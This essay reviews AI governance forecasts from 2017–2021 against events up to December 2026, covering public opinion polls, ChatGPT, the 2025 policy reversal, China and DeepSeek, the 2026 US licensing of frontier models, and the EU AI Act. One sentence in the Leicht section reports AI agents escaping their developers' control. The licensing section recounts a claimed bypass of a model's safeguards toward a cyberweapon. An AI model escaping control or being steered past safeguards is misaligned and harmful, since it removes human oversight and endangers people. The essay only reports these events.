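Dafoe cited Yudkowsky's essay for the Wright quotation in his 2018 agenda, but had mixed views about the public. He grouped public opinion with inequality, surveillance and forms of government, and called these questions "generally less relevant to short timelines (e.g. AGI comes within 10 years)". He did not say why, but presumably he thought that such things change over several elections and that a short timeline would include few.

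A few pages later Dafoe gave an example of opinion moving much faster. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade people that Sputnik was unimportant. The public was alarmed anyway, and within months the government had reorganized its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe also mentioned bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy. He wanted researchers to anticipate swings in opinion, partly because he feared such swings would lead to badly considered rules.

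If public opinion can change policy within months, it matters even when AGI is only a few years away. The Sputnik passage is therefore hard to reconcile with the remark about short timelines, and it was the more accurate of the two about 2023.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) wrote in the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion survey, that "we expect the public to become more influential over time". They were comparing AI with immigration, trade and climate change, where public opinion had already shaped policy.

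Other predictions were less formal. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that talking home robots or an "AI Chernobyl" might change public attitudes at once. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, recalled concluding in 2022 that a flood of interest was coming. Language models' test scores were approaching a level at which he thought Google would see the models as a threat to its search engine, and well-connected people at a rich person's party were getting anxious. He moved much of his time from technical work to outreach that year. A researcher at an AI company had expected the subject to go mainstream, but gradually, and wished the field had prepared some "huge asks".

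These recollections were written after the event, when it is easy to remember having been right. A shift from technical work to outreach in 2022, however, is better evidence than a remembered opinion. Another commenter, by contrast, said the field's thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged people from seeking a wide audience.

### What Americans thought in June 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's survey shows what Americans thought about AI before attention turned to language models. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 adults for them between June 6 and 14, 2018. To compare AI with other dangers, they took 15 global risks from a World Economic Forum report and showed each respondent five at random. Respondents estimated how likely each was to happen within ten years and how much harm it would do.

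Respondents rated AI among the less likely and less harmful risks, alongside synthetic biology. They considered natural disasters, extreme weather and cyberattacks the most likely, and weapons of mass destruction the most harmful.

The low ranking did not mean that people thought AI safe. The median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, which was far sooner than most researchers expected. Zhang and Dafoe supposed, for the sake of argument, that only machines like these could do global harm. In that case

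$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{such machines}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{such machines})$$

and they calculated that the last term would have to be 80 percent to fit people's answers. Multiplying 0.54 by 0.80 puts the chance of global harm from AI within a decade at about 43 percent. A risk of that size could rank near the bottom only because respondents thought nearly everything was likely. Taken together, their answers implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that many people had simply drifted towards the middle option, 40 to 60 percent, so the order of the risks is more informative than the numbers.

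Other answers show that the public was cautious but not very interested. Eighty-two percent agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, and only 6 percent disagreed. Twelve percent thought very advanced AI would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. But when people rated 13 problems AI might cause, they rated privacy, surveillance, fake content and cyberattacks highest. They considered the failure of a critical AI system, described as killing at least a tenth of humanity, less important than machines accidentally hurting individual users. Zhang and Dafoe took this to mean that people discount events they think unlikely.

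Warnings had little effect in the same survey. Some respondents read a short article in which Stephen Hawking urged countries to use AI for the good of all people instead of racing towards a catastrophic war. The article did not change their views on military spending or cooperation with China. An article quoting Elon Musk on the danger of an arms race slightly reduced support for more military AI.

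Public awareness of AI was also low. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and most of their own respondents did not realize that Google Search used it.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has advised the British government on AI since 2017, recalls in *Governing AI for humanity* (2025) that over Christmas everybody from government ministers to the media was playing with ChatGPT "without really understanding what they were doing".

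The parallel with Sputnik is close. Specialists had known for more than two years what GPT-3 could do, just as American intelligence had known about Soviet rockets. In both cases, the public reacted when it could see the technology for itself.

Yudkowsky had predicted that some scientists would take AGI seriously only when a machine seemed smart in conversation, and he thought AGI would already have arrived by then. A reader later asked under his essay whether ChatGPT was an AGI, since it seemed pretty smart in conversation. Even someone who noticed this sign could dispute whether it meant AGI had arrived.

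In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), more than 30,000 people signed it. The laboratories did not pause, but the letter attracted heavy media coverage and strong criticism from people working on AI policy. The paper describes a growing conflict between those most worried about AI's existing effects on society and those most worried about future dangers, a division that already existed in 2018 but had mattered less when few outsiders were paying attention.

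On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. It contained no new evidence, but it made the worry safer to express because each signatory could see who else had signed. Yudkowsky had described a fire alarm as serving this function.

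Governments acted next. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In March, the British government had published a white paper on encouraging innovation, but Hall says it gained little attention because everyone was arguing about ChatGPT.

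Biden's executive order on AI came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The United States responded faster to Sputnik, but a military rival had launched Sputnik, and most people had experienced nothing worse from ChatGPT than a wrong answer.

Hall thinks that technology companies exaggerated the threat to humanity and that the media made it frightening. She considered the generative AI of January 2025 incapable of going rogue, but she allowed that later systems might, and she supported government testing. If she is right, the attention of 2023 partly went to the wrong thing. It was still the opposite of what Yudkowsky had forecast, because the technology itself had prompted it and the danger discussed was extinction.

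### Concern rose once and stayed

The best record of the change comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 percent | 45 percent | 18 percent |
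| December 2022 | 38 percent | 46 percent | 15 percent |
| July–August 2023 | 52 percent | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| August 2024 | 51 percent | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| June 2025 | 50 percent | 38 percent | 10 percent |
| June 2026 | 52 percent | 37 percent | 9 percent |

The second survey took place two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when concern had hardly moved. Concern then rose by 14 points in less than eight months, while the share with mixed feelings fell by ten points and the excited share by five. In the three years since, concern has stayed within two points of 52 percent, a difference about the size of the margin of error, while the models have improved greatly.

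The timing of the surveys doesn't show why opinion changed. Between the second and third surveys, people tried ChatGPT, GPT-4 came out, thousands signed the pause letter, and newspapers wrote about extinction. The warnings may have changed minds, or people may have drawn their own conclusions from software that could do part of their jobs.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. Familiarity has evidently not made people less worried, at least on average.

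Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 95 percent of adults had heard at least a little about AI. Having heard a little is a lower bar than being familiar, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 2017 poll. Even so, a population in which nearly everyone has heard of AI and half use it is very different from the one Zhang and Dafoe described.

### What the pessimists got wrong

In 2023, some people who had argued with Yudkowsky's circle before ChatGPT said the pessimists had been plainly wrong about governance. They said politicians had acted while AI was still fairly harmless, because its abilities improved visibly over years and because people do listen to experts about new dangers. Anyone who had expected a machine to go from obscurity to world domination in days had also assumed that nobody outside would have time to respond, so the critics thought visible, gradual improvement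 should lead the pessimists to revise both beliefs. They concluded that regulation was likely anyway and that researchers should concentrate on making it good.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion denied that the field had been unprepared. He pointed to sympathetic articles in nearly every major Western newspaper and to British government funding for AI safety, and credited twenty years of groundwork by people who had worried about AI early. He conceded that the record looked like failure to anyone who thought, as Yudkowsky did, that only strict international treaties would be enough.

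If the early groundwork produced the public attention of 2023, more advocacy should produce more of it. If the models produced it, the attention would have come anyway, and the early researchers' main contribution was to have arguments and signatories ready. The failure of the Hawking article in 2018 favors the second explanation, though a short text in a survey is a weak test of what years of advocacy can do.

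As of December 2026, events have undercut Yudkowsky's broader forecast but not his narrower one. ChatGPT made it respectable to worry about AI without the help of a Hollywood movie, but it did not produce agreement about when to act or what to do. No sign has yet persuaded everyone that AGI will arrive within a particular number of years, and the survey forecasts of 2023 differed by decades depending on how the researchers worded the question.

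The optimists' evidence does least to answer his doubt about institutions. A hearing, a summit and an executive order show that governments paid attention, but they are weaker evidence that governments will adopt measures that work and keep them.

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress, so the main American policy from 2023 lasted less than 15 months. In February, at the next major summit, in Paris, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the final agreement. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation, while Hall says she and others heard that Britain refused because the text didn't mention safety and security.

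Pew's measure of American concern barely changed, from 51 percent before the repeal to 50 percent after it. Concern and policy had risen together in 2023, but the policy was reversed in 2025 without a matching fall in concern, so majority concern is evidently not enough to keep a policy in place.

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, anticipated some of this in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024). He argued that the chance to make policy had opened in late 2022, before most of the large harms existed, so advocates had to ask for rules about systems that nobody had built, such as ones that could escape their users. Such rules would impose immediate costs on companies without noticeably improving anyone's life. Advocates also had to describe frightening scenarios to get a hearing, and lost credibility when the scenarios were slow to arrive. Leicht's example was AI-designed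 pathogens, which some policymakers came to consider more urgent than the evidence later justified.

Leicht thought the effort had left behind an organized opposition. In California, critics of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, kept campaigning even after the bill's sponsors made substantial concessions, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Leicht expected the same people to oppose the next bill more effectively, because they now knew one another and knew which arguments worked. In Europe, lawmakers had rewritten the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but he feared safety advocates would share the blame for the rest of an unpopular law.

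Leicht's favorite result was the creation of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. They had built up expertise and provoked little resistance. Their later history mostly supports him. In 2025 the British and American institutes both lost the word "safety" from their names, which shows that politics affected them, but both survived, unlike Biden's order.

Other evidence weakens his argument. He doubted that the early campaigns had made comprehensive safety laws much more likely by 2028. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law is narrower than the bill that failed, so it does not refute him. But a failed campaign can give experience to its supporters as well as its opponents, and state senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, had learned from the first attempt.

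Leicht also admitted that his advice to wait depended on harms growing gradually, with moderate harms serving as warnings before the worst ones. Anyone who expected a sudden jump in harm would have been right to try everything in 2023. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the sort of moderate harm he had in mind, and by then agents had already escaped their developers' control.

### A second wave of attention

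By the fall of 2026, the risk of losing control of AI had become an ordinary political subject. In September, some leaders of the AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) introduces a poll from that month by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

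About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. The questions differ from those asked in 2018, but the results resemble the 82 percent who wanted careful management then, so the 2026 answer may not be a new demand. Americans favored caution before most of them had used the technology, and they didn't have to give anything up to say so.

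A high rating also doesn't show that people will vote on the issue. Respondents were judging goals for AI policy, not weighing AI against issues like the price of food. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought a candidate would almost certainly take up AI in the next presidential election, and that it might become a central issue. Trump did campaign on repealing Biden's order in 2024, but AI was never central. It came closer in the 2026 midterms, although Ortutay and Sanders report that the prominent subject in major races was data centers, which voters can see.

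Many people also have more personal worries than extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. Pew Research Center likewise found worry about job losses rising in 2026, though its general measure of concern was flat. A politician could respond to such voters by helping displaced workers, without doing anything about the control of powerful models.

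Trump's position changed several times that fall. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force named the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His government had by then begun to intervene in which models companies could release, so his speeches did not fully reflect his policy.

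Trump's main reason for resisting a slowdown was competition with China, but slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll called that competition highly important, and 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. Such disapproval would normally give the other party an opportunity, but few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A voter who wants AI under human control therefore has no obvious way to vote for it.

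## Predictions of who would lead: companies, governments or China

Trump's main argument against slowing down assumes that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is the country that might overtake it. Governance researchers had to make similar assumptions. Anyone choosing between writing a treaty, which binds governments, and a code of conduct, which binds companies, has to guess who will build advanced AI. Between 2017 and 2020, several researchers studied this question.

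### Counting the AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, tried to list everyone working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects and called the figure a lower bound. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72 across 37 countries.

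The researchers searched journals, conference proceedings, websites, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly in English. A project qualified if it was working towards AGI or something equivalent, such as human-level intelligence, and had shown any visible activity in the past three years, even a blog post. The researchers recorded where each project was based, what kind of institution ran it, how many people it employed, whether it had military connections and how seriously it took safety.

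The survey left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the people running them explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Language models are a product of deep learning. The researchers knew that some experts expected deep learning to lead to AGI, but there were too many projects to survey individually, and including them would mainly have shown that a lot of people were doing deep learning. Under this rule, a company that was very good at training large networks would not appear if it never said it was trying to build AGI.

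Thirty of the 72 projects on the resulting list were small, which usually meant about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were little more than one person's GitHub page. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two were academic projects in Lausanne that studied and simulated the brain.

Two of those four became leaders in language models, so Fitzgerald and colleagues were right to suggest that policymakers might concentrate on the largest projects. They also warned that size could be a misleading guide to ability, as it proved to be for the brain projects.

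Their main finding, that the field had changed little between 2017 and 2020 once they allowed for their wider search, has held up less well. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020, just after OpenAI presented GPT-3. Their entry for OpenAI includes Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 but not GPT-3. Counting projects and staff can show whether the number of competitors has changed, but not whether one of them has found a method that works.

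The researchers' findings about institutions held up better. Private companies hosted 39 of the AGI projects active in 2020, up from 32 in 2017, while the number at universities fell from 21 to 15. No government had a large AGI project, and the researchers saw no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they could not rule out secret programs. They concluded that governments would probably regulate private research rather than lead it. This has held as of December 2026, since companies built all the leading models.

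### A small laboratory with a rich partner

Jade Leung, then head of research at GovAI, gave the talk *Who do we want to control human-level AI?* in 2019, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-2. She thought the biggest governments and technology firms were the most likely to develop advanced AI, and gave the US government, Google, the Chinese government and the Chinese search company Baidu as examples. Of the four, only Google is among the leaders as of December 2026.

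The prediction that size would matter was half right. OpenAI had a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT and took the lead, but it could compete with companies many times its size only because Microsoft supplied money and computers. Microsoft also had its own AI research group, which Fitzgerald and colleagues listed as a separate and smaller project.

Those resources mattered more each year. GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 to train, while Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which no university department could afford. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, according to an AI Index count cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026).

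Kim contrasts this with the early internet. The US Defense Department began that network in 1969, federal agencies defined its protocols, and universities built much of it. When companies arrived in the 1990s, the government still had influence over the foundations. With language models, private companies built the foundations, so governments have less influence over the technology and know less about where it is going.

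The rising cost of training leading models also made one governance proposal less useful. Fitzgerald and colleagues had noticed that academic projects were declining, but still saw a significant role for university boards that review risky research. These boards have little to review if their universities cannot afford to train a leading model.

Dafoe had given an economic reason to expect few leaders. An AI service is expensive to develop but cheap to provide to one more customer. A good service also attracts customers, whose data helps to improve it. He thought these effects could create an international oligopoly, in which a few firms capture most of the value. The strongest public models in December 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he was right to expect few leaders. It is too early to say whether the same three will keep most of the profits.

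Anthropic's history suggests that cost was a bigger barrier than data. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included Jared Kaplan, first author on the scaling-laws paper, and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper. The company started with no customer data, which should have been a severe handicap if Dafoe's second effect was the important one. But its founders knew how to train large models, and investors such as Amazon gave them the money and computers to do it.

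### What AI workers could demand

Companies find it hard to ignore employees who can leave and found a rival. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He attributed their successes to the workers' strong bargaining power, since companies badly needed scarce AI talent, and to their coherent shared culture. He considered both crucial to the future of such activism.

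The best-known success had come in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

A much larger test came on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

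The episode supported Belfield's premise about bargaining power, because almost all the staff could threaten to continue the same work for another employer. But they used that power to defeat the board meant to restrain the company, so scarce workers do not necessarily use their power to push for more caution. Many of them also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

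Smaller groups that wanted more caution achieved less. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". After press reports that month, OpenAI released most former employees from agreements not to criticize it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff warn the public about risks. None of this stopped a product, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.

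Belfield's account can explain the difference. OpenAI's staff had bargaining power in both cases, but they were nearly unanimous about Altman and divided about safety. His second condition, a common aim, was therefore met only in the first case, and it is harder to maintain as companies grow and hire people who never belonged to the community of 2018.

In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Nobody yet knows whether they will get their way. The talent shortage that gave workers power may also be easing, since a company has less reason to fear losing programmers if its models can do much of their work.

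### The case for China

The best-known argument that China would catch up came from Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business there. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee argued that deep learning was a breakthrough of the kind that comes once in several decades, and that the main task now was to apply it. In this age of implementation, he thought, a company with competent engineers and a lot of data would beat one with better scientists and less data. China had more internet users than any other country, and they left detailed records by paying for things with their phones. It also had fiercely competitive entrepreneurs and a government eager for people to use AI.

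Lee divided AI into four kinds and estimated the balance between the two countries in each:

| Kind of AI | China–US balance in 2018 | Expected balance in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (recommendations, advertising) | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business (lending, insurance, diagnosis) | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception (faces, speech, sensors) | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous (cars, drones, robots) | 10–90 | 50–50 |

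A program that can write, translate and answer questions about almost anything fits none of these rows. Lee did allow that the best researchers would matter again if there were another breakthrough as important as deep learning, and he thought Google was the company most likely to make it. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors, in 2017.

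Ding (2018) had already questioned the argument about data. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* scored China and the United States on four drivers of AI: hardware, data, research and commercial activity. Each score estimated the country's share of the world total. Overall, China scored 17 and the United States 33, and China was ahead only on data.

Ding then asked how important data would have to be for China to draw level. Let $d$, $h$, $r$ and $c$ be a country's shares in data, hardware, research and commerce, and let $k$ be the weight of data compared with each of the others. The overall score is then

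$$S = \frac{k\,d + h + r + c}{k + 3}$$

If all four count equally, $k$ is 1. Raising $k$ helps China, but Ding found that $k$ would have to exceed 4 for the two scores to be equal. Anyone who expected data to put China ahead therefore had to believe that data mattered over four times as much as either chips or research.

He called the index a first estimate and said that the exact numbers mattered less than the differences between them. He also doubted that lax privacy rules would keep helping Chinese companies, because China had a new data protection law. He argued that Chinese ministries, local governments, companies and academic laboratories were pursuing their own interests rather than following a single AI plan run from the top.

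Language models weakened Lee's premise about data. Developers trained the early ones mainly on public web text, which companies in any country could collect and much of which was in English. Chinese shopping records were of little use for this. Developers also needed advanced chips and skilled researchers, and Ding had rated China behind on both. In October 2022, the US government worsened China's position on chips by restricting exports of advanced ones to the country.

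Lee had better evidence for the uses he listed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* reports that in 2017 China won about 900 patents related to facial recognition, while the United States won fewer than 150. But patents measure invention, and Lee's main claim was about application. Ding later argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is weak at application. He expected its limited adoption of earlier information technologies and regulatory obstacles to slow the spread of AI through its economy. It is too early to tell who was right, because a general-purpose technology can take decades to spread.

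### DeepSeek and the lead in open weights

In 2023 the most capable language models were American, and Lee founded a company, 01.AI, to build Chinese ones. The gap then narrowed faster than most people expected. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company owned by the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that reasoned step by step and solved problems about as well as OpenAI's comparable model. Anyone could download its weights. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good models would need as many chips as they had thought.

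Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also released strong open-weight models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best models American companies offer as services.

Nobody considered in this section predicted that China would remain behind overall while its companies led in models that they give away. Lee expected Chinese companies to lead by using their own customers' data. Ding was right that China would remain behind. DeepSeek, which was not a government champion when it became famous, also fits his description of a Chinese AI industry in which private companies set their own direction.

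The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues could not have included DeepSeek, which did not yet exist. The five projects it listed as based in China were Baidu's and Tencent's laboratories, two brain-research programs at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a project on GitHub. Fitzgerald and colleagues also counted nine projects with some Chinese involvement, six of which involved the United States too, and took this as a sign of more cooperation than competition. The chip controls weakened that interpretation within about two years.

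Who leads now depends on the definition of leadership. The most capable models have been American throughout. But a business that wants to run and modify a model on its own computers has good reason to choose a Chinese one, and may not care that an American company offers a better model only as a service. Most early forecasts didn't distinguish between these two kinds of leadership, because it was not yet clear that different countries could lead in each.

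### When the state would step in

Dafoe raised another possibility in 2018, that governments would take control of AI without building it. He thought a government that came to see general AI as a critical military or economic asset might try to "control, close, and securitize" the research. To securitize something is to treat it as a matter of national security. He asked which legal tools a government could use and how companies would respond.

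In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) used history to study the question. She classed AI as a strategic general purpose technology, one that can produce great economic value and substantially affect national security. She argued that the politics of such technologies follow a distinct pattern, which she modeled as a life cycle involving the state, firms and researchers. Each has its own goals, resources and constraints, so they sometimes help one another and sometimes conflict.

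Leung's cases were aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. Cryptography turned out to be especially relevant. For decades the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, until companies and researchers helped loosen the rules in the 1990s. Anyone who expected AI to follow the same path had reason to watch export law.

For years there was little sign of governments taking the lead. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some reporting but did not let the government decide which models companies could release. In April 2026, Kim still described governments as structurally absent from the foundations of AI. She suggested that they copy the regulation of genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when governments set the conditions under which products could enter the food supply rather than competing with biotechnology companies.

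The US government began to set conditions two months later, through a less orderly process than Kim had in mind. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had alarmed officials, and the White House drafted an executive order on testing such models. According to the legal site Lawfare, the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before the start, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly called to object. Critics said the draft would slow American companies in the race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

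Trump signed a weaker version twelve days later, on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 in the draft. They can also work with officials to choose those partners. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

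### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

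The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on export regulations that cover information as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a license, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

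The law fits some versions of the order better than others. A model's weights are clearly technology, but customers never receive them, because the model runs on Anthropic's computers. Instructions for a cyberattack might also count as controlled technology, which would justify blocking certain answers. A ban on any foreign use of the model is harder to defend, since export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law was enough.

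Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Anthropic had reason to suspect a grudge, because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". But Amodei had written that month that government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

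### Licensing in practice

The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after less than three weeks, but other companies had noticed them. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), a risk consultancy's assessment, reports that OpenAI complied but did not want the arrangement to become permanent. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

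By mid-July, officials were also deciding which organizations could use the newest models first, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, disagrees with that official. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, he argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, although no single step did. In his view, the government now decides what standard a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse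 a "voluntary" request. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to secret and unchecked power, which a president could use to favor a political party or a company in which his family had invested.

The effect can fairly be called licensing, but an ordinary license has published conditions and a way to appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not released its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) presents the executive order more as a continuation of the administration's usual reliance on broad executive discretion than as a turn towards regulation. On that view, a later president could abandon the system as easily as Trump adopted it.

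Dafoe's forecast of state control was therefore early rather than wrong. He gave no date, and for nearly eight years events offered little support for it. When the government did act, it gave a security agency the task of classifying models and decided who could use them. It reached this position through a dispute over one company's safeguards and through export law, which within AI it had applied almost only to chips. Leung's choice of cryptography as a case looks better after June 2026 than when she submitted her thesis.

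The new controls may also affect the contest with China. RANE warned that limits on American releases could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), from the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, reported in August that the American review excludes open-weight models, and called the distinction strange. The exclusion has a practical reason, since nobody can recall downloaded weights, but it means the review does not cover the kind of model in which Chinese companies lead.

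It is too early to judge Dafoe's more drastic possibility, that a government might run AI research itself. As of December 2026, private companies still own the leading American laboratories and decide what to train. If a government took one over, Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that states would regulate AI rather than develop it would prove wrong after all.

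## The European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act and rules based on uses

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act relied on a premise shared by much of the AI ethics and policy work of 2018 to 2021. The premise was that an AI system has an intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or helping the police identify suspects, and that anyone who knows the purpose can judge the risk.

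The premise suited a time when developers trained each system for one task, and it fit the evidence that ethics scholars had collected. Software that misjudges the faces of darker-skinned women, as the programs in Buolamwini's test did, is a far more serious problem in a police investigation than in a photo album. Lawyers found the approach familiar because the EU already regulated toys, machinery and medical devices in much the same way. Under those rules, a manufacturer states what the product is for, shows that it is safe for that purpose, and may then sell it.

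### Four levels of risk

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on April 21, 2021. According to its summary page, the proposal is meant to address the "risks of specific uses of AI", which it sorts into four levels.

| Level of risk | Example | What the draft required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring of citizens by public authorities | A ban |
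| High | Ranking job applicants | Checks before sale and continuing duties afterwards |
| Limited | A chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | Nothing new |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* defends basing rules on uses as proportionate. It says the law should intervene only where concern is justified now or can reasonably be expected in the near future, so that makers of harmless products don't bear the cost of compliance. The Commission also called its definition of AI "future-proof" and promised ways to adapt the law as the technology changed.

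Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. The program is high-risk because its instructions and advertising state that purpose and employment is on the draft's list of high-risk areas. The company, which the draft calls the provider, must train the program on good data, document how it works, test its accuracy and make sure a person can oversee it. Before selling it, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the program meets these requirements. The employer who buys it must follow the instructions and watch for problems.

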